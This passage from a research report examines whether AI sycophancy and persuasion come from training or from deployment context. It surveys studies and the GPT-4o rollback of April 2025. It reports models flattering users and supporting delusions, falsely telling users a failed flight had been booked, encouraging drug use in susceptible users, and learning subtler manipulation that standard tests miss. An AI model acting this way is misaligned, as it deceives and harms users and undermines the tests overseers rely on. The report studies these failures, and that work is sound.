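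Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, and the corrections did on the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on the first group of questions and less common on the second, as the theory predicts. Preference optimisation can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

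The bias in this mechanism depends on what the user believes. A rater who likes agreement will reward support for cash grants when the user supports them and criticism when the user opposes them. This likely reinforces the opinions users already hold. Moving users in general toward one side would need another cause, such as the one-sided audiences in Törnberg and colleagues' experiment.

### How much the raters contribute

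Researchers at Meta have questioned how much human raters are to blame for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that agreeing with a true claim is not sycophancy, so a preference for agreement matters only where the claim needed correcting.

In three datasets, preferred responses tended to be more agreeable than rejected ones, though the gap varied. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters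 favoured agreement by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment's raters leaned against it by 2.3 points.

These results weaken the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn to supply it, but they do not rule out a large effect. Excluding ties, the Anthropic raters chose the more agreeable response about 59 per cent of the time, and the example above shows how much optimisation can magnify a preference of that size. The difference between the datasets also supports the training view, because it suggests that developers could make a model less sycophantic by changing who rates the responses and what they ask the raters to judge.

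Developers now often have language models score responses against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 admirable values, including supportiveness and empathy. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of Llama 3.2 3B with these rubrics and others with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases and the second in 36.9 per cent. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 percentage points.

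A gap of 3 points is small, especially as the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce one. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions. A copy trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.9 per cent of the time, so most of the behaviour remained regardless of the rubric. It must have come from earlier training or another source, and 1,000 steps of further training changed it little.

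### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which millions of people were already using, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI describes each GPT-4o update as a new round of post-training. The episode resembles a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control change one factor and leave most others alone. The training changed, but users kept the same product and a single generative model still wrote the replies.

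OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version of ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes it as uncritically praising virtually any idea and supporting delusions.

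OpenAI's tests had not caught this. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. That response was a poor safeguard because the new reward signal also measured users' approval.

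Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted in its first public statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The episode shows that a change in training can make a widely used chatbot much more sycophantic without a new architecture. OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is less clear which change was responsible. The deployment context also played a part, since OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases and that the new system prompt removed much of the negative impact before the company restored the old weights. Many users complained about the replies, but OpenAI did not report how far the replies had changed anyone's beliefs.

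### Rewards for changing the user

A sycophantic model fits its reply to the user's existing opinion. Training on feedback may also reward a model for changing the user's opinions, because a person whose opinions have changed may give higher ratings.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard training methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man called Bob who does not want to see conspiracy theories. He values the first one a system shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, and it keeps growing. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings over more than two steps therefore does best by converting him, even though he would have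 objected at the start.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he already believed in conspiracy theories when developers recorded his preferences, the best policy would be to keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that, in many situations, the system can do nothing.

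In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether real training finds the harmful strategy, which an argument about objectives does not establish. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost every test, and trained it on ratings from language models playing the users. After only a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and told others that it had booked their flights when the booking had failed.

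One of Williams and colleagues' scenarios closely resembles Carroll and colleagues' argument. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking, and gave higher ratings later in the conversation if they did it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, and give more weight to a test in which only 2 per cent of simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and treated everyone else properly, so the change would hardly have shown in an average over all users.

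*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two open models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The prompts told the models to stay truthful, but rewarding audience approval often made them less honest, though not always. After one form of the training, the share of Qwen's messages containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for social media posts and from 5.7 to 7.2 per cent for election messages. For Llama's social media posts, the share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent after training.

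### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Training can also give a model habits that extend to subjects not in the training data. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing all deliberately deceptive arguments. They then had the model talk to simulated users who rejected a given claim, without instructing it to change their minds. The table gives the share of first replies in which the model tried to persuade the user to accept the claim.

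| Type of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial topics | 78% | 77% |

Where the original model usually acknowledged several points of view, the fine-tuned one often took a side and argued for it.

Chang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which brings out a trait such as sycophancy without changing the model's weights, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it writes. The steered models displayed the intended traits, but their attempts at persuasion did not consistently increase. Even a pattern derived from examples of persuasion in the test itself made no reliable difference. By contrast, fine-tuning on the replies of an "evil" character raised the rate of attempts to persuade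 users of plainly harmful claims from 0 to 82 per cent.

The contrast favours the training view, since the habit of arguing appeared when the researchers changed the model's weights but did not reliably appear when they steered its activity. However, the evidence comes from one fairly small model, and other ways of steering might work better. Attempts to persuade can also fail, and these users were simulated.

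Training a model to be friendlier can also have unintended effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models trained on responses that had been rewritten to keep every factual detail but add empathy, reassurance and a more intimate tone. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic. A company could easily make this change to please its customers, without intending to change what the model tells them.

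### Training sycophancy out

If training causes sycophancy, further training should be able to reduce it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce sycophancy. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed and tested at least 150 methods on Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on a single processor, and none could train the model to copy a stronger model's answers.

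The best method closed 26.4 per cent of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score. A model that began by resisting sycophancy 40 per cent of the time would reach about 56 per cent. Results varied widely across the three tests combined in this figure. The method closed 67.7 per cent of the gap on giving unbiased feedback about a user's work and 33.3 per cent on judging personal conflicts. The combined figure implies that it closed only about 8 per cent on the third test, which uses factual questions where the user suggests an answer.

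The form of training mattered more than the data. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, they closed no more than 6 per cent of the gap, however they chose the examples. The best method used activation steering to make the model less sycophantic, then trained the unsteered model to reproduce the steered model's output probabilities, so that it no longer needed steering.

Chen and colleagues applied the same approach to ten different failures, and each time the resulting model scored worse at following instructions. For five of the other failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the tests were too small to detect most losses of less than about 11 points. The agents also found an unusually original method that did well on the sycophancy tests but was barely better than the untreated model in longer simulated conversations.

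Other attempts have had larger effects. According to a research proposal reproduced in Chen and colleagues' appendix, Irpan and others trained Gemma-2-2B to give the same answer when a question included social pressure as when it didn't. The model's rate of avoiding sycophancy rose from 48.9 to about 62 per cent, and its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

The approach also seems to work on much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 designed about 2,400 examples to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures at once. The trained model scored 65 per cent in a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

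### Whether retraining only changes the form

A defender of the architecture view can accept all these results and still argue that retraining only replaces one kind of influence with another that may be harder to see.

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They tried to prevent manipulation by mixing safety examples into the training data and using another language model to filter out problematic conversations. Both measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation and often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A falling score may therefore mean that the model has switched to behavior the test doesn't detect.

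Training can reduce a model's sycophancy below its starting level. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false claim. In the earlier example, their method sets the penalty at about 0.41, which cancels the raters' preference and returns the rate of agreement to the old model's 30 per cent. It goes no lower because they set out only to stop optimisation from making sycophancy worse. Doubling the penalty would reduce agreement to 5 per cent when β is 5. Agreement is hard to detect reliably in practice, since a reply can endorse a claim just by what it leaves out, and training against a flawed detector would favour endorsements that it misses.

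The architecture view is right that models can influence users however they are trained. A chatbot that tells a user her claim is false may change her mind as much as one that flatters her, and most people would want it to. But this doesn't show that architecture determines the direction or size of the influence. Identical models given opposite feedback developed opposite political leanings, and retraining reduced sycophancy by amounts that varied with the method.

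Nearly all these measurements concern what models write, but El and Zou ran one test with human readers. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the copy they had trained on simulated customers, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained copy's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). The two models had the same architecture, so training alone made the descriptions more persuasive, at least by readers' own account of what they would buy.

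## The case that deployment context and system design decide

Before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, some campaigns used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how one vendor, Convos.ai, sets them up. The campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and website, and the chatbot discusses only that material. It runs on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT or Claude. A voter who asked that model about the same topics through an ordinary chat product might well get a balanced answer.

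The context view starts from cases like this. Companies that rent the same model get the same weights, so the weights cannot explain why one product argues for a candidate while another sets out both sides. On this view, influence is a property of the deployed system, so it makes little sense to ask how much a model influences people without saying how it is set up.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people talk with OpenAI's GPT-5 about a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money. The system prompt told the model to argue for or against, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Its personality mattered much less. These ratings don't show whether participants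 changed their minds, but the experiment does show that a few lines of text hidden from users can make the same model argue either side of a question and change how much people trust it.

### How the user words the message

The user supplies part of the context too. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of a message affects the reply when its content stays the same. They started with 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model rewrote each question in ten other ways, as plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that…") and convictions ("I am convinced that…"). Some of these were in the first person and some were about "the user", and each had a positive and a negative version. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 messages ten times. Two language models graded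 the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

Replies to questions scored close to zero, while Dubois and colleagues report that replies to the other messages scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose with the user's certainty, from statements to beliefs to convictions, and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

Part of the gap between questions and statements is built into the comparison, since a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The effect of certainty is harder to attribute to the comparison itself, because "I believe" and "I am convinced" introduce the same claim. The same is true of the results of a second experiment, in which the user had stated an opinion and the researchers changed only what the model did with it. Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" roughly halved the odds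 of a reply exceeding any given sycophancy score. Telling it to rewrite the message as a question before answering cut those odds by a factor of about 2.6. When a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question, the factor was about 5.4. (These factors are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.) Hiding the user's opinion therefore reduced sycophancy more than telling the model to resist it.

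These results all concern single messages that a language model wrote and other language models graded. Nobody measured whether a less sycophantic reply left a reader with a different belief.

### Long conversations and stored memory

People who use a chatbot every day give it far more than one sentence to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students at American colleges to use the study's chatbot for two weeks as they would use any other. Each student sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then had five models give personal advice, with and without this chat history, and used a language model to judge whether the advice was too agreeable.

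A short user profile, like those that memory features store, raised excessive agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. But Llama became 25 per cent more agreeable when given the user's conversations rather than a profile, and 15 per cent more agreeable when given an artificial conversation unrelated to the user. For Llama, a long context seems to encourage agreement even when it contains nothing about the user's views.

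Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics, and asked the students how well each explanation reflected their own views. Explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the history. They moved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Which notes a memory feature keeps turns out to matter a great deal. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality. Later they asked the model a related question. In some runs the model had the full earlier conversation in front of it, and in others only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had kept. The researchers counted how often a question that the model answered correctly without any history now got the wrong answer that the user's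 misconception favoured. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The weights are the same in every row. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved much like GPT-5.2 on the moral dilemmas, rising from 1.6 per cent with the full conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0's notes.

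Bensal and colleagues trace most of the increase to the step that extracts the notes, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on the moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant in the earlier conversation had supported the misconception or criticised it (43.7 against 42.1 per cent). With Zep, which seems to retain more of the assistant's side, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent. When the user accepted the criticism and admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 per cent. The researchers also lowered the rates for one memory system by storing the assistant's turns as well, or by storing a summary of the conversation, and neither change involves retraining the model.

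The same notes can also help when the stored belief is correct. On moral dilemmas that the model had answered wrongly without the note, it switched to the right answer 72 to 87 per cent of the time. Memory thus makes the model defer more to users' beliefs, whether they are right or wrong. *PersistBench* (2026) counts this as sycophancy only where a stored belief affects an answer that should not depend on it. The moral dilemmas are less clear-cut than the table suggests, because a model may take a remembered moral rule as a preference it should respect. But the researchers drew the dilemmas from a collection that excluded controversial norms, so there was broad agreement about which answer was right.

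### Detail and confidence

Companies also decide, through instructions and interface design, how long and how assertive replies are. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu and colleagues tested how these qualities affect beliefs among 304 people in the United States. Each participant rated 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not be set to 50. They rated each claim before and after reading an AI response. Responses with little detail had one source and one fact, while detailed ones had at least two of each, plus statistics. A language model rewrote the responses in three tones: hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, and highly confident ("undoubtedly").

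Participants moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position when its tone was hedged, 15.6 when it was neutral and 13.2 when it was highly confident. Extra detail added an estimated 3.7 points. Detail and a neutral tone each more than doubled the odds that a participant would change sides, but a highly confident tone had no significant effect on those odds. A chatbot that sounds certain may put off people who disagree with it.

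On the opinion questions, the AI supported the participant's initial view half the time and opposed it the other half. Agreement with the AI rose from 50 per cent to 65.2 per cent. A second chance to think cannot easily explain this rise, because participants who drifted towards the middle would have moved closer to an AI that disagreed with them but further from one that agreed. The experimenters also chose the direction of the influence and reversed it at will.

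The effect of tone is better evidence for the context view than the effect of detail. Two sources and a statistic are better grounds for belief than one source, so a reader who is persuaded more by the detailed response may be weighing the evidence properly. The neutral and hedged responses contained the same evidence, yet their effects differed by 5 points. Readers could reasonably discount a hedged answer if the hedge reflected real doubt, but here the researchers had asked for it.

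### A moral outlook

Instructions can set how a model reasons as well as its tone. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made one version of GPT-4o that reasoned as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and another that reasoned as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on well-being. The researchers say in the main text only that they embedded these principles, and describe the method in a supplement. If they used fine-tuning, the result would partly support the training view.

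In the first of two studies, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again, over about 49 exchanges per person. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

A person who refuses to sacrifice one stranger to save five might be following a rule, or might just doubt that it would work. The study therefore used a method that separates the two outlooks. In ten "incongruent" dilemmas a harmful act does more good than harm, so the outlooks conflict. In ten "congruent" ones it does not, so both reject it. The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability U and, when she does not, rejects harm on principle with probability D. This gives

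U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harmful act in nine of the ten congruent dilemmas and five of the ten incongruent ones has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Lyu and colleagues report rescaled scores, which typically differed by about 1 point between people in the same group.

| Version of GPT-4o | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
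|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian | U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each version raised the score for its own outlook and left the other roughly unchanged. The effects were large, and about 72 per cent of the rise in D and 81 per cent of the rise in U remained after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. They may be right, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, and some may have remembered the answers they had reached with the chatbot's help.

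The second study partly addresses this worry because it also measured policy views. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. About a third of them had judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The deontological version again raised D, and people with a higher D were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. For abortion rights, the rise in D lowered willingness by an estimated half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian version raised U, but this had no significant effect on policy views. Because the list includes causes of both the left and the right, the deontological version seems to have made people warier of new policies in general rather than more partisan. These policy estimates are less certain than the changes in D and U, because they depend on a statistical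 model of how D affects policy views and the researchers randomised only the chatbot.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Lyu and colleagues required people to discuss every dilemma with the chatbot. In ordinary life, users choose what to talk about, which limits what hidden instructions can achieve. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot for the same period. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

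Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The open and covert conditions differed in several ways besides openness, which is the main reason not to conclude that covert arguments are 21 times weaker than open ones. The open conversation was about persuasion from beginning to end, while the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening. Everyone in the third group was supposed to have the open conversation, whether or not the policy interested them. That conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument made in the second week. The ratio also depends on the scale, and is nearer 11 in standard deviations.

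The average effect of the covert chatbot is the product of two quantities:

average effect = share of users who met the argument × average effect on those users

An average of 1 point could mean that every user encountered the argument and moved by 1 point. It could equally mean that about one user in 21 encountered it and moved by 21 points, the same amount as people did in the open conversation. Covert argument hardly works in the first case, but in the second it works very well on the few users who encounter it. Telling these apart would require an experiment that gave people open and covert arguments about the same subject in conversations of the same length.

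The contrast does show that a chatbot's effect can be far larger when an experimenter sets the topic than when users do. Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Simon (2026) had similarly argued, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that an ability to persuade may be hard to turn into influence outside the laboratory.

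The inference is persuasive for general-purpose chatbots and economic policy, but people may bring up their health or relationships much more often, which would give a slanted chatbot many more chances to influence them. Some operators also start the conversation themselves. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs campaign chatbots, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million text messages during the 2026 campaign, and that they led to over 35,000 conversations. That is only a little more than one conversation per hundred messages, but still more than most campaigns could hold without chatbots.

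The experiment also measured movement away from each person's starting view. Opponents of the policy heard arguments for it and supporters heard arguments against it, so even a large effect would mainly have brought the two camps closer together. An operator with a cause would push everyone the same way, so we can infer little from the 1-point result about how far such a campaign could shift the public as a whole.

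This evidence supports the context view by confirming that the size of the influence depends heavily on the circumstances of use. But it also complicates that view. The operator controlled the hidden instructions for eight weeks and had very little influence, because the users' purposes determined how often those instructions mattered.

### Whether context merely selects

Defenders of the training view can accept all of these results and reply that a prompt only selects behaviour that the weights already make possible. GPT-4o can argue as a utilitarian because it learned from a lot of utilitarian writing, and no system prompt could make a model with random weights do the same.

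Differences between models show that context alone does not determine how agreeable or persuasive they are. The memory profiles that made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 per cent more agreeable had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. In the experiments by Dubois and colleagues, the odds of exceeding a given sycophancy score were nearly five times as high for GPT-4o as for GPT-5, a gap almost as large as the one between leaving a message unchanged and having a separate model rewrite it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The models may differ in architecture as well as training, so these comparisons do not establish that training alone caused the differences.

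The argument is wrong to say "merely." Suppose that a model can write either a balanced or a one-sided reply about cash grants, and that two companies rent it. One tells it to give both sides, the other tells it to oppose the grants, and each company has a million users. Training made both replies possible, but it cannot explain why the second company's users read only the case against the grants, because that was the company's decision. The company's choice between the available replies is therefore as much a cause of its users' beliefs as the training that made those replies available.

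Context also adds information that the weights never contained, such as a campaign's press release from last week or a note that the user distrusts her doctor. The model gets this information only through its prompt, so "selection" doesn't fully describe what context does.

The objection is right that training determines how much a given context can do. A developer can train a model to give the same answer regardless of the user's profile, or to refuse certain instructions from the companies that rent it. The more firmly the developer does so, the less those companies' choices matter. Context therefore explains the direction of influence very well where the developer has left it open, as with the opposing opinions in Eder and colleagues' experiment. It explains the size of the influence less completely, since the same change of context has large effects on some models and no detectable effect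 on others.

### Who controls each lever

If context matters this much, who sets it also matters. The parties involved are the developer that trains the model, the company that deploys it in a product, and the user. The developer and the deployer are often the same firm, as when OpenAI runs ChatGPT, but a business that rents a model only deploys it.

| Lever | Developer | Deploying company | User |
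|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the message | can train the model to answer a claim as it would a question | can have the message rewritten before the model answers | writes it |
| Memory | can train the model to rely on notes only where relevant | decides what the product stores and retrieves | can retract a mistaken claim, and delete notes if the product allows |
| Detail and confidence | sets the default through training | can change it with a system prompt | can ask for sources or a plainer answer |
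| Moral or political outlook | sets the default and the limits | chooses within those limits | can ask for another view |
| Topic | can restrict some topics | can restrict topics, or start the conversation | usually chooses |

Users can do less in practice than their column suggests. Asking a question instead of stating a conviction is easy, and Dubois and colleagues recommend it, but few people know that it makes a difference. A user also can't easily object to a system prompt she cannot see, or to a note that preserved her mistake and left out the correction. Her own judgement of the chatbot is a poor guide too, since participants in Eder and colleagues' experiment put more trust in the version that agreed with them.

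The deploying company has the most ways to change how a model influences users, and it can make those changes fastest, as OpenAI did when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt before restoring the old weights. A company that wants more influence over its users can act just as quickly. It can also choose how much to tell them. In most American states, according to CBS News, a campaign does not have to tell voters they are texting with an AI.

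## At which stage of training sycophancy appears

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference optimisation, because raters and reward models often favour replies that agree with the user. If this were the only cause, base models, which have not gone through preference optimisation, should show little sycophancy. If they show a lot, preference optimisation may strengthen or weaken the tendency but cannot be its origin.

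A base model may be sycophantic because of its training text, even before a company makes it into an assistant. People wrote most of that text for one another, and people defer to experts, flatter their friends and back down in arguments, so the model may have learned to do the same. To show that the architecture is the cause, one would have to show that sycophancy appears whatever text a model learns from.

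### The early dispute

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace the disagreement back to 2022, when Perez and others found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions the user stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, nostalgebraist, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models, using questions about research on language processing. The base models showed little or no sycophancy. Only later models with instruction tuning, a loose name for post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, clearly agreed with the user. Also in 2023, Wei and others found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion weights or more. It increased with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further.

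Larger comparisons in 2026 did not settle the matter. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested the base and released versions of five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user had come to believe the answer was C, an irrelevant fact that pointed to a wrong option, or a fake record of the model's own earlier answer. For four of the five models, the base version switched from a right answer to the suggested one less than 4 per cent as often as the released version did. These are counts, so a base model that knows fewer answers has fewer right answers to give up. Rates allow a fairer comparison. OLMo-2, the only model whose intermediate versions they also tested, gave up 5.3 per cent of its right answers as a base model and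 57.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the tuned models were less sycophantic overall. On identical questions, pressure towards a wrong answer made base models give up the right one 23.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent for instruction-tuned models. Under the kind of pressure that worked best on each model, the tuned version was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions were small models, with 4 billion weights or fewer.

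By these figures, post-training made OLMo-2 almost eleven times as likely to abandon a correct answer, but made a wider range of models about 30 per cent less likely to do so. The studies used different questions and cues, which may explain part of the conflict. How often a model changes its answers is also a poor measure of how much a user's claim affects it.

### Gap, push and flip

When a user contradicts a model's answer, the model may keep it because the user's claim hardly affected it, or because its initial confidence was so high that even a large effect did not change the answer. To tell these cases apart, Yao and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, for which they can read the probability of each option directly from the model.

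They define the gap as the lead of the model's own answer over the answer that somebody suggests:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

They measure it once for the bare question and again after adding a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The push is the amount by which the gap shrinks:

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. Both quantities are log-odds, because a difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. If a model assigns its own answer three times the probability of the suggested one, the gap is log 3, or about 1.1.

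Suppose a user asks what happened to working hours in a trial of cash grants and suggests that they fell sharply, when the right answer is that they hardly changed. The invented numbers below illustrate how a base model and a post-trained model might respond.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right and suggested answers, before | 60% and 20% | 96% and 0.8% |
| Gap before | log 3 = 1.1 | log 120 = 4.8 |
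| Right and suggested answers, after | 36% and 48% | 90% and 7.5% |
| Gap after | log 0.75 = −0.3 | log 12 = 2.5 |
| Push | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Does the answer flip? | Yes | No |

The suggestion shifts the post-trained model more than the base model, dividing its odds in favour of the right answer by ten rather than four. But the post-trained model started with odds of 120 to 1, so its odds are still 12 to 1 and it keeps its answer. Researchers who recorded only changed answers would therefore judge it less sycophantic than the base model.

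Real models behave much like this. Yao and colleagues found that post-training widened the gap between a model's top answer and its second choice by a factor of about 2 to 20. Accuracy rose by up to 17 percentage points on one of four sets of questions, but by only a few points on most of the others. Model size mattered much less than post-training, and a base model with 70 billion weights had a smaller gap than a post-trained model with 8 billion.

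De Marez and colleagues, who split robustness into similar parts, found that instruction tuning widened the median gap by 10.75 and increased the push by a median of 2.67. Much of both increases arose because tuned models give more extreme probabilities to everything. After an adjustment for this, the tuned models were still clearly firmer, but the push was about the same as before tuning. The tuned models therefore flipped less often because they were more confident, not because they were more resistant to what users say.

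This helps the user in some ways, but Yao and colleagues point out that a firm model is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

### Deference to a claim in the prompt

A model shows deference when it moves towards a claim in the prompt, whether or not its answer flips. Yao and colleagues looked for deference in 13 versions of open models from five lineages (OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Tülu 3). A lineage is a base model and the versions that developers trained from it, though Tülu 3 is counted separately from Llama 3.1 despite starting from the same base. The researchers added one-sentence suggestions to the prompts, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was, and how strongly the person stated it.

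Every base model deferred, and different suggestions affected it in nearly the same order of strength as they affected the versions trained from it. For example, a professor's statement generally pushed a model more than the same statement from a stranger who is usually wrong, and "I insist" pushed it more than "I think the answer might be". The researchers made ten such comparisons in each base model and its released descendant, on four sets of questions, and the direction of the difference matched in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training mainly changed the size of the differences, which grew several-fold in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral but hardly at all in the models descended from Llama 3.1.

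Deferring to a professor is not necessarily sycophancy, because a professor's opinion is evidence. The models' response to insistence is harder to defend, because a user who insists gives no further reason to believe the claim. In the main tests, an insistent user swayed the models more than a professor did. Larger models gave the professor relatively more weight, even before post-training. De Marez and colleagues, using different wordings, found that an expert's endorsement was the most effective kind of pressure, flipping 55 per cent of answers. A user who was very sure flipped 47 per cent, and one who was very unsure flipped 17 per cent.

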